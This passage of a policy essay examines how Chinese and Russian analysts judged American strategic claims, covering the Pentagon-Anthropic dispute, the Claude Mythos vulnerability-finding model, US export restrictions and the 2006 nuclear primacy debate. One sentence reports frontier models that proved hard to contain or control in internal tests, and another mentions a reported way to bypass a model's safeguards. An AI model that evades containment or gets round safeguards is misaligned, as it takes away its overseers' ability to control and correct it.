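Some of the wording was also old. In November 2023, the defence ministry's spokesman Wu Qian had opposed using an AI lead to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, without mentioning hegemony. The Chinese government's 2025 paper for the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* (roughly, "China's Submission on the Opportunities and Challenges of Military AI"), added that states should not use AI to seek 绝对军事优势 ("absolute military superiority").

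Jiang replaced "superiority" with "hegemony", a word Chinese officials use as an accusation. By Miller's method of reading Chinese sources, that change would be worth noting, though a single use doesn't establish a new official line. Jiang may have wanted to avoid repeating 优势 ("superiority"), which he uses earlier in the sentence for the technological lead.

Both spokespeople were answering questions about press reports of government conduct. The foreign ministry also sometimes responds to a company head. In September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about a new essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. Guo criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. The remarks they quote do not promise any measures. Mao's reply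 in March was stronger, and it concerned something the US government was reportedly preparing to do.

Beijing's next steps are unclear. If Mao's account is accurate, Chinese diplomats had already complained privately. "All measures necessary" could cover almost anything, and no public Chinese measure can be traced to either statement. Two months later Xi and Trump agreed to start official talks on AI, which doesn't suggest that Beijing saw the dispute as a reason to stop talking.

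### Caught by their own argument

Chinese commentators wrote about Anthropic itself far more freely than the ministries did. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed articles published on social media and in official and semi-official outlets in the first weeks of the dispute. Many were gleeful that a company that had spent years warning Washington about China had itself been labeled a national security risk, a label the government had previously kept for firms from hostile countries.

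A recurring argument was that the more an AI company persuades officials that its product is a strategic weapon, the stronger the state's claim to control it. American AI companies had described their technology as vital to national security because that brought them contracts, favourable rules and protection from Chinese competitors. Several writers thought Anthropic had strengthened the state's claim over its own technology in this way, and the survey cites Amodei's comparison of chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea as an example. A government that took the comparison seriously would be unlikely to let the manufacturer decide how to use the weapon.

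The scholar Gao Lingyun concluded more broadly that national security had become "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests". Other commentators thought a company could still choose whether to work for the military, but could not tell the military how to use what it had bought.

The argument about national security rhetoric is good whether or not Amodei was sincere, but some of the evidence for it is weaker. In February, Anthropic decided to stop promising that it would pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds, and commentators also cited this as proof that the state's priorities always win. But the promise was about how the company developed its models, and ordinary competition could explain why Anthropic dropped it. The Atlantic Council doesn't count the articles or say how many made each argument, so its survey shows which ideas were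 in circulation but not how common they were.

Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, spoke to *China Daily* for Yang's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026), the university's summary, reports his view that language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, a position close to Amodei's. Jiang thought the danger came from Washington's push to build AI into its armed forces, which could start a global arms race, and he wanted the major powers to agree on red lines.

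Zhang's June article looks at what the Pentagon did after it broke with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, and the list of companies soon grew to eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said that using many suppliers would keep it from depending on one. Zhang also noticed that no single company can enforce its own rules under this arrangement, because the military can turn to another.

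Google's contract is Zhang's best example. According to press reports, it states that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Anthropic had insisted on nearly the same two limits. But the contract gives Google no right to veto a lawful government decision. Zhang concluded that in a classified setting, a company's principles might not be verifiable constraints.

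Zhang did not treat any of this as proof of a plan for hegemony, and quoted the Pentagon's press release on the strategy, in which Hegseth wanted to "ensure we lead in military AI", a milder phrase than the memo's. Zhang also declined to blame AI, on the available evidence, for the strike near a school in Minab, Iran. The article also gives the Pentagon's case that if companies could restrict classified systems as they pleased, unelected firms would make some of the country's security decisions.

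### Whether a private capability is a state capability

Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a measure of American strength in 2016 without asking whether its makers could have refused to help the Pentagon. The dispute with Anthropic provided an argument for doing so. If a company can't refuse the state, the state has access to whatever the company's models can do, regardless of its chief executive's intentions. An analyst in Beijing who accepted this argument would spend less time on Amodei's motives and more on Claude's capabilities.

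The ruling that Anthropic won provides some of the best evidence for the argument. The Pentagon had suggested that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Lin found that it couldn't, because once the military has a model on its systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. This helped to clear the company of being a potential saboteur, but it also means that the two limits existed only in the contract. A Chinese planner has little reason to rely on a contract between two American parties, particularly when the supplier might never discover a breach.

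Supporters of the Pentagon reason much as the Chinese commentators do, but they approve of the result. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but readers in Beijing might not find that reassuring, given what happened to Anthropic when it tried.

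Anthropic's conduct is nevertheless evidence against the claim that American companies cannot refuse. It publicly refused the defense secretary, sued him and won in one of two courts. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, which makes the refusal a costly signal. The government also pushed Anthropic away, which is hard to reconcile with trying to absorb its technology, and Hegseth never used the law that might have compelled the company to comply.

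An analyst can learn a lot about Anthropic from its refusal, but much less about American power. OpenAI and Google also make frontier models, and both signed. If the Pentagon can get a model nearly as good from another supplier, it loses only the difference in quality, and only for the two disputed uses. An analyst estimating American military strength would therefore be nearly right to count the whole industry's capability as available to the state, even though the strongest version of the Chinese argument, that no company can refuse, is false.

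If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, refusing the Pentagon will become safer, and more companies might refuse. The Pentagon could still buy from companies that don't refuse.

None of this shows what the US government is trying to achieve, since a state that can draw on every private laboratory might want to dominate China or only to deter it. The January memo is better evidence of US aims because it comes from the official who directs the forces.

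### The American argument about Chinese companies

American officials have long warned that Chinese companies must help their government, including its military and intelligence services, under measures such as the National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law. The Atlantic Council found that Chinese analysts applied the same argument to the United States, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it.

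The two cases are not equal. Anthropic could argue in open court that its government had broken the law, and a judge agreed. No Chinese AI company is known to have sued the PLA over how it uses a model. Zhang acknowledges that the Chinese state also plays a more direct part in military AI, and cites CSET's count of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes remained important suppliers in those contracts.

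The difference matters more for judging intentions than strength. An American company's opinions are better evidence of what the company wants, because it can disagree with its government and survive. But military planners on either side would be unwise to assume that a rival's best private models won't be used in a war. American officials who count a Chinese company's models as available to the PLA have weak grounds to object when Beijing does the same with OpenAI's or Google's.

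Beijing also gains from the comparison. The Action Plan calls on other countries to build on American AI, and some may hesitate if they believe the Pentagon can use any American company as it likes. The Atlantic Council notes that China benefits from making American AI look both chaotic and militarised. These two images don't fit together well, because a government that bans one of its best suppliers, tells contractors to remove its products and then tells them they need not does not appear to have smoothly brought private industry under state control. A customer who distrusts American AI because of the government's power over its companies would also have to distrust DeepSeek for the same reason.

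## Claude Mythos: a company's claims about its own model

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers use to break into computers. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The partners that Anthropic named in this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and none was Chinese.

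Outsiders could test part of what Amodei's company, Anthropic, said about Mythos, but not his opinion that democracies must stay ahead of China. For example, Anthropic said the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a software library for video and audio. FFmpeg's code is public, so a Chinese engineer could confirm that the flaw was real, though not that the model had found it without human help.

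### Few doubts about the model, more about the motive

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated some of the first Chinese reactions to the model. Claude is officially unavailable in China, where some people call it "anti-China AI" (反华AI), but many Chinese programmers like Anthropic's coding tool. ChinaTalk found few commentators who loudly doubted what Anthropic said Mythos could do. Commentators disagreed more about why Anthropic was holding it back.

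Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), a well-known technology account, read the announcement largely as a pricing decision by a company that might soon sell shares. After using $100 million of free credit, the partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The account thought these prices might become standard for models of this class. It accepted that Anthropic had real safety concerns, but thought calling the model too strong to release also gave the company power over prices and customers.

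Founder Park, a publication for startup founders, was harsher. Its article imagined Amodei warning that evil nations would soon have the same capability, offering protection to companies that shared Anthropic's values, and asking them to wire the money. "Collecting protection money makes money too," the article said. But its parent publication, GeekPark, ran an opinion piece defending Anthropic, which argued that the company had to reveal the threat so that people would prepare, and that releasing the model itself could set off a catastrophe. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an also thought it made sense to give large companies a head start.

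Chinese writers had cited Anthropic's commercial motive as a reason to discount Amodei's essays. That motive is a weaker reason to doubt its claims about Mythos, because a company can't keep charging for protection that doesn't work, and Glasswing's partners have security staff who would soon notice. A reader could think Anthropic greedy and still take the model seriously, as Founder Park did. It is harder to say whether withholding Mythos was a costly signal. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, but if Cyber Zen Heart was right, scarcity also helped it charge more.

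China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC assumed that the model worked and asked what exclusion would do to China. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices rely heavily on open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's partners could learn of the flaws and fix them early, while Chinese vendors would have to find them on their own, at greater cost and with their systems exposed for longer. The analysts also expected hackers working for states to become harder to detect as such capabilities spread.

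They overstated part of this. When open-source maintainers release a fix, Chinese users can install it too, though later than a partner who knew of the flaw in advance. Exclusion probably matters more for software that only Chinese organisations use, which American partners have little reason to check. But the warning did not depend on any view of Washington's intentions, because criminals as well as American spies could exploit an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software.

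### What outside tests could settle

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an assessment of Mythos within about a week of the announcement. Digital Today reported that Mythos scored 73% on expert-level cybersecurity tasks and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, noted that some were sceptical of Anthropic's story at first but that the model impressed those who tested it. The British government then took the step, unusual for a single piece of software, of writing an open letter to businesses about the threat.

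The institute doesn't sell Mythos, so its results are much better evidence than Anthropic's own. A sceptic in Beijing could still object that Britain is an American ally. Success in a simulation also doesn't show how well the model would attack a company whose staff were actively defending against it.

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that many security specialists thought the alarm had gone too far. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was deciding which ones mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official,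 said most threats still didn't involve AI.

These specialists did not dispute that the model was an improvement, but they disputed its consequences, since attackers who already have more flaws than they can use gain little from a longer list. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels by mid-September without a proportionate rise in attacks. That was only five months after the announcement, and attackers may have needed longer to adopt the new tools.

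According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the National Security Agency was already testing Mythos by 12 May. This gave Chinese officials a more specific reason to worry, since the agency could want the model for defence, attack or both. Axios noted that China was also testing the offensive abilities of frontier models, and that Anthropic had accused Beijing the previous November of using Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

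| What Anthropic said or implied | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws | The British institute and the partner companies | Largely confirmed |
| General release would be dangerous | Specialists could judge, but nobody could test it in advance | Disputed |
| Safety was the reason for holding it back | Nobody outside the company | Unknown |
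| Partners would use it for defence | The partners themselves | The NSA's testing raised the possibility of other uses |

### Concern reaches China

The South China Morning Post's *Cybersecurity* page shows how the mood changed over a month. On 10 April, three days after the announcement, the newspaper contrasted urgent talks among American financial officials with a more cautious approach at Chinese banks. By 23 April it reported that Mythos had "energised" China's cybersecurity industry. On 27 April it described a move from scepticism to concern, although experts thought there was less panic than elsewhere because Beijing supervises its AI industry strictly. On 10 May it quoted a prediction that "China's own Mythos will definitely emerge".

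The British tests came about two weeks before the article on growing concern, so they could have helped to change minds, though none of the Chinese readers quoted here mentions them. The American restrictions came in June, too late to have caused the change. Chinese security companies also had an interest in spreading alarm, because it made their products easier to sell. The shift in opinion may also have been smaller than the newspaper's account suggests, since most of the commentators ChinaTalk translated had believed Anthropic from the start.

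### Eighteen days of American restrictions

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and a consumer version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut foreigners off from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and cited national security without specifying the concern. It still looked like official confirmation that the models were dangerous. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

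Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" a few days earlier.

The order was a costly signal in that it hurt a leading American company and its customers, but it was weak evidence of what Mythos could do. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and saw it find only a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, so it had reason to play down the danger, just as it had reason to play it up in April. Its two statements don't conflict, because the second was about one technique used on Fable, not the full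 abilities of Mythos.

The order also changed little for China, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before. The foreigners who lost access were mostly customers in other countries and Anthropic's own staff. Concern about China may still have been part of the reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter, according to Fortune (2026).

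Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the order might even help Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Customers can run an open model on their own machines, where US officials cannot switch it off.

The order did show how quickly Washington could decide who may use a private company's model. Hegseth had threatened in February to force Anthropic to supply the military, and in June another department made the company stop supplying almost everyone else. Someone in Beijing who already thought of Mythos as an American weapon could take that as confirmation, though the power to withhold a model from foreigners does not prove a plan to use it against them.

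Some readers may also have missed that Lutnick lifted the June cut-off. In early August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* still cited the cut-off as evidence of how dangerous Mythos was, without mentioning that it had ended.

### A Chinese deterrent

On 24 June, while the restrictions were still in force, Zhou Hongyi told a cybersecurity conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou founded 360 Security Technology, a large Chinese security company. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that he said Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, and that American organisations could scan Chinese systems with a model that China was not even allowed to see. He wanted a Chinese equivalent as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

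In Shen's account, Zhou also called the United States "astute" for creating Project Glasswing. Anthropic had created it, while it was suing the government. Zhou was treating a private firm's choice of partners as national strategy, much as Chinese officers had treated AlphaGo as an American military asset.

Zhou also had a commercial interest, since he pitched his own company's product in the same speech, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026). His warning is therefore no better as evidence than an American executive's warning about China. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose, because a country can protect itself from a software flaw by repairing it. A Chinese Mythos would be useful for finding flaws in Chinese systems even if the United States had no hostile plans.

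Zhipu, a Beijing company, released a model in June that could match Mythos in some cybersecurity scenarios, according to security researchers cited in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. It was as good as the latest American models at finding bugs but behind them on other tasks. That gave Chinese officials a way to judge Anthropic's claim without trusting Anthropic or the British government, because if a Chinese model could find large numbers of serious flaws, it was easy to believe that an American one could too.

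A comparable Chinese model should also have made Mythos less frightening, since China could use its own model to find the same flaws first. But the reports of official anxiety came more than a month later. Officials may have worried about the tasks where Zhipu still lagged, or about what the NSA was doing with Mythos.

### What officials feared and prepared

In early August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the opening of the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is rare evidence of what Chinese officials think in private, but Xi was due to visit the United States on 24 September, and officials who wanted access to Mythos, or limits on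 its use, had reason to make their fears known.

The officials had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They were drafting countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first, which was preparation for a trade dispute more than a response to a military threat. The options included sanctions and placing American firms on a restricted list. Anthropic does not operate in China, so The Next Web expected such a penalty to have little commercial effect.

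On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so by Miller's rule his words carry far more weight than Zhou's. According to Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, Chen wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to weaponise both. He warned that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

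Chen took the models as evidence of capability. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and automate complex attacks, but Martin notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. In his list of six AI risks, Chen put the threat to the Communist Party's political security before hacking, especially the use of AI to spread rumours and stir up hostility. His ministry benefits from a sense of danger, and he said nothing about China's own hacking.

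A day later the internet regulator issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework is only guidance and deals mainly with AI agents and robots. The regulator could hardly have written it in response to an article published the day before.

Mythos had a clearer effect on diplomacy. By the time Trump met Xi in May, it had put AI safety back on the US-China agenda, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Officials expected to hold AI talks before Xi's September visit, but in July the Chinese side was still asking what the agenda would be, partly to decide whom to send.

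Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Yuyuan Tantian set a condition for the talks on 30 August. Before any "substantive" discussion, Washington would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account also called for the two sides to decide together what counted as a real security threat and what was merely competition. The demand was partly a bargaining position, but audits would also let Beijing check an American company's claims without relying on the company or an American ally, which it could not do in April.

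### Models that no outsider can test

Mythos was unusually easy to check for a model that the public couldn't use. In November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Such models have no published price or foreign customers that a Chinese analyst could use to check the claims, so the analyst must again judge whether the people describing them are sincere.

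Chinese observers of American AI seem to have the most trouble judging sincerity. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that political analysts in Beijing explain American executives' actions by balance sheets and opinion polls, and expect to find a coordinated plot against China. In Zhang's view, they often miss how strongly Americans believe what they say and how much they fight among themselves. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, many Americans were frightened by the news, but people in China were sceptical. Analysts with those habits would probably also look for a commercial motive behind a report of secret models.

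Some Chinese engineers believe Mythos is highly capable and fear Anthropic's control of it. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". His post drew sympathetic coverage from outlets including the state-owned Yicai. Liu feared a future in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI, which differs from the fear officials described to Bloomberg. He did not accuse the US government of planning to attack China.

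The US and Chinese governments may make companies' claims about their models harder to check. By July, each was considering blocking access to its country's best AI, Axios reported. Founder Park had warned in April that once companies stop selling their best models, competitors can no longer copy them and will struggle even to find out how they work. Chinese intelligence analysts would have the same difficulty, and might have to assume the worst about models they could not examine.

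## Russia: the 2006 nuclear primacy article and American AI statements

In March 2006, two American professors wrote in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Moscow had to judge how much private authors reveal about their government's plans, as Beijing must with American essays on AI. A claim about nuclear superiority is easier to check than one about an unreleased AI model, because foreign analysts can count missile silos and submarines. The evidence of Russia's reaction is unusually good because a leaked American cable records what some Russians told US diplomats in private.

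### An attack on paper

From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons that neither could destroy all of the other's in a surprise attack, so whoever struck first would suffer a devastating reply. Strategists call this stalemate mutual assured destruction (MAD). *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that it was ending and that the United States was about to regain "nuclear primacy". In nuclear terms, a country with primacy has military dominance in the strict sense, because it can destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces and so prevent retaliation.

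"The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy" cited improvements in US nuclear forces and the decay of Russia's. The US Navy had put more accurate missiles and more powerful warheads on its submarines and moved more of those submarines to the Pacific, while the Air Force had improved its bombers and land-based missiles. Russia's missile submarines had made 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000, so all nine were usually in port, where they were easy targets. Russia's radar network also had a gap towards the Pacific.

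Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested the effect with a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia, using standard unclassified formulas. They aimed the most accurate weapons at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, since Russia would struggle to see these coming. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. That remained true if American weapons were 20% less accurate than expected, or only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder than expected. Lieber and Press stressed that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that they were not predicting one.

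A textbook formula shows why accuracy matters so much in such models. If an explosion destroys a silo within a distance *r*, and half of the warheads land within a distance *c* of their target, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²). In the invented example below, *r* is 200 metres and the attacker fires two working warheads at each of 100 silos.

| Typical miss (*c*) | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left out of 100 |
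|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 94% | Fewer than 1 |
| 120 metres (20% worse) | 85% | About 2 |
| 150 metres (50% worse) | 71% | 8 or 9 |

Eight or nine surviving missiles could destroy several American cities, so if the attacker was wrong about its weapons' accuracy, a first strike it expected to succeed could end in catastrophe.

Lieber and Press (2006) published a longer version, *The End of MAD?*, in the academic journal *International Security*. In its summary, they wrote that the United States "could conceivably" disarm its rivals, which is more cautious than the claim in *Foreign Affairs* that it probably soon would be able to. Russian politicians reacted to the *Foreign Affairs* version.

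### From capability to intent

Lieber and Press also thought the evidence suggested that "Washington is, in fact, deliberately seeking nuclear primacy". The Navy was fitting about a thousand submarine warheads with a new fuse that let them explode at ground level, which is the best way to destroy a missile silo. The United States already had more than a thousand warheads that could attack bunkers or caves, so the need to fight terrorists or small hostile states could not explain the upgrade. Competition between the armed services for money didn't explain it either, because the programmes mostly improved existing weapons and recycled old parts.

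Lieber and Press viewed missile defence the same way. Russia could easily overwhelm an American shield with a full attack, but the shield might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. They added that the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy openly aimed for forces strong enough to discourage others from trying to match them.

Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence services reasoned this way, inferring an adversary's intentions from its weapons. One objection is that the same weapons can serve different aims. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), by Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, offers an alternative explanation. Blair ran the World Security Institute, a research organisation, and Chen edited the *Washington Observer*. They explained that American war plans had long required the ability to destroy 70 to 90% of Soviet targets in each of four categories, including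 nuclear forces. In 1991 planners had assigned 69 warheads to a single radar site north of Moscow to be sure of destroying it. Commanders facing such requirements would want more accurate warheads even if they had given up on destroying every target.

Blair and Chen concluded that the United States had not deliberately pursued a first-strike strategy. Their account is plausible, but it would not have reassured many people in Moscow, because a plan to destroy up to 90% of a country's nuclear forces is almost as alarming as a plan to destroy all of them.

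### A "semi-official statement"

The article reached the top of the Russian government within weeks, and two officials raised it with the American ambassador, William Burns, though they would not normally need to discuss a journal article by two professors with him. According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's confidential cable of 31 March, *U.S. NUCLEAR PRIMACY ARTICLE HITS A NERVE* (2006), a deputy foreign minister raised it on 28 March and the Kremlin's foreign policy adviser did so two days later.

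Alexei Arbatov, a former member of parliament who chaired an advisory group at Russia's Security Council, told the embassy that the article mattered because its appearance in *Foreign Affairs* gave it the aura of a "semi-official statement". He acknowledged that its authors were not well known. The journal's publisher, the Council on Foreign Relations, is a private organisation, but a reader in Moscow could reasonably assume that the journal's editors knew what senior people in Washington were thinking.

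Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, described the same reaction in the *Financial Times* on 29 March. He wrote that the article had had an explosive effect, and that even Russian journalists and analysts not given to hysteria or anti-Americanism saw it as "an expression of the U.S. official stance". His account is valuable because he was complaining about the damage rather than trying to stir up hostility. He thought anyone wanting to drive Russia and China to cooperate on missiles and nuclear technology could hardly have found a more skilful way to do it.

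Others were more suspicious. "Many people think it's not a coincidence," the Moscow analyst Dmitri Suslov told The Christian Science Monitor (*In Moscow, buzz over arms race II*). He said they believed someone had "ordered" the nuclear primacy article. Leonid Ivashov, a retired defence ministry official, called it a political means of pressuring Russia. Arbatov said some people in the Kremlin saw it as one of a series of attacks, along with demeaning references to Russia in the US National Security Strategy and an accusation that Moscow had passed military information to Saddam Hussein.

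The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, publicly called the article "not serious" and took it as a sign that some Americans disliked Russia's good relations with China. But a defence minister can hardly admit that his country's nuclear forces might not survive an attack, so his statement is weak evidence of what he thought.

According to the U.S. Embassy Moscow cable, Russian officials and experts knew that the article did not formally represent the US government, but many suspected that someone in government had sponsored it or that it accurately reflected influential views there. Neither the cable nor the published replies contain evidence of sponsorship. The second suspicion was more reasonable because Lieber and Press could quote the administration's own strategy to support their argument. It also didn't require a conspiracy, only that two professors who studied American forces had understood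 the purpose of those forces.

Diplomats who wanted Washington to take the problem seriously had some reason to stress Russian alarm, but their account matches Gaidar's and what Suslov told an American newspaper several weeks later.

### What the American denial achieved

Burns told the Russians who raised the article with him that it gave its authors' views and badly misrepresented US policy. At the end of March, his embassy nevertheless reported wide suspicion. It advised senior American visitors, including the general in charge of US nuclear forces, to expect Russians to ask whether the United States was "seeking, or at least expecting" to have nuclear primacy, so denying that it sought primacy would not have fully answered the question.

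The Defense Department replied publicly that autumn in *Nuclear Exchange*, a set of letters in *Foreign Affairs* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006). Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, began his letter by saying that the essay contained so many errors on so grave a topic that the department had to correct the record. According to Blair and Chen's summary, he called the idea of an American first-strike strategy "an erroneous inference" and cited presidential statements, official reviews and large cuts in US nuclear forces as evidence of a policy of deterring attack by threatening retaliation.

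Keith Payne, a former senior defence official in the Bush administration, made a similar case using declassified documents. He argued that American policymakers had given up on winning a nuclear war by the mid-1960s. The United States had also recently retired its Peacekeeper missiles, which were particularly good at destroying silos, and had almost no defences against a large nuclear attack.

Lieber and Press answered that a smaller arsenal could be deadlier. The Air Force was fitting warheads from the retired Peacekeepers to its remaining missiles and improving their guidance to match. Lieber and Press also cited declassified plans for striking the Soviet Union first, dating from as late as 1969, after the time when Payne thought policy had changed. Blair and Chen accept that such options survived until at least the late 1980s, but they point out that striking first is different from being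 able to destroy everything. A government might want to fire early because it expected to lose many of its own weapons if it waited.

Flory had the authority to speak for the department, so his denial made clear that the article did not express its views. The denial was much weaker as evidence of intent, because a government that wanted nuclear primacy would also have denied it, and the cuts Flory cited were compatible with the improvements that worried Moscow. Cancelling the new fuse would have been more persuasive, because a government seeking primacy would have wanted to keep it. The letters also appeared about six months after the article, long after Russian leaders had felt obliged to defend their forces in public.

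### What experts could check

Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces then at Stanford University, challenged the technical case in *Open to question* (2006), a letter to the journal. He objected that Lieber and Press relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. Their article cited falls of 39% in Russia's long-range bombers, 58% in its intercontinental missiles and 80% in its missile submarines since the last days of the Soviet Union. Both countries had made deep cuts after the Cold War, so these figures do not by themselves prove decay. Podvig also thought the state of Russia's early-warning network mattered less than it seemed, because detecting missiles launched from submarines would not give Russian leaders much more time to assess an attack.

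Blair and Chen agreed with him about warning times but thought Lieber and Press were right that Russia probably couldn't launch its missiles before American warheads arrived. They criticised other assumptions:

- American bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime. Arming the first of them would take at least 12 hours and preparing most of the force about 72, and Russia would very probably notice.
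- Lieber and Press treated all 291 of Russia's SS-25 mobile missiles as vulnerable, either because they were at their bases or because satellites could see them. People with access to intelligence told Blair and Chen that one or two regiments were usually out in the field, and there was little public evidence that the United States could track them.
- Public estimates of how accurately American missiles hit their targets varied by 30% or more. If the professors' estimate was too optimistic and accuracy also fell in wartime, the total error might reach 40 or 50%, well beyond what they had tested.

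Blair and Chen thought that between a handful and a few dozen Russian mobile weapons would survive, enough, in their view, to deter any American president from an unprovoked attack. But they also noted that Lieber and Press had left out an attack on Russia's command system, which might prevent Moscow from ordering any retaliation. Lieber and Press had acknowledged that a real American plan could be more effective than theirs.

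Experts who largely agreed on how many missiles each country had still reached very different conclusions, because they disagreed about things that are much harder to count, such as where the mobile missiles were on a particular day and what Russia would notice before an attack. Russian officers knew some of these answers far better than American professors did. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired defence ministry specialist, told the press that the article exaggerated Russia's inability to deter an attack but was more accurate about the general decline of its forces. This suggests that informed Russians could accept part of the claim about capability without accepting the conclusion.

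Blair and Chen dated the collapse of Russia's nuclear position to 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and submarine and missile patrols fell sharply. They argued that the imbalance caused neither a nuclear arms race nor rising tension for about 15 years afterwards. If they are right, the weapons alone do not explain the alarm, because Russian officials had quietly tolerated the imbalance until a famous journal published an article describing it.

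There are other explanations for the timing. In 2001 the United States had announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and relations had grown worse for other reasons. An article about a disarming strike was more frightening once missile defences might intercept the missiles that survived. The article also embarrassed the Russian government at home. Vitaly Shlykov, who had worked for Soviet military intelligence, called it a major blow to Vladimir Putin's prestige because it exposed him to accusations of neglecting defence.

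### What Moscow did

Putin issued a statement soon after the article appeared. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he insisted that Russia would spend more on weapons and called keeping the minimum nuclear force needed for deterrence a top priority. Shlykov predicted that Putin would now spend whatever modernisation required. In April Russia's leading missile designer, Yuri Solomonov, said that within two months Moscow would inform Washington of important changes to Russian forces.

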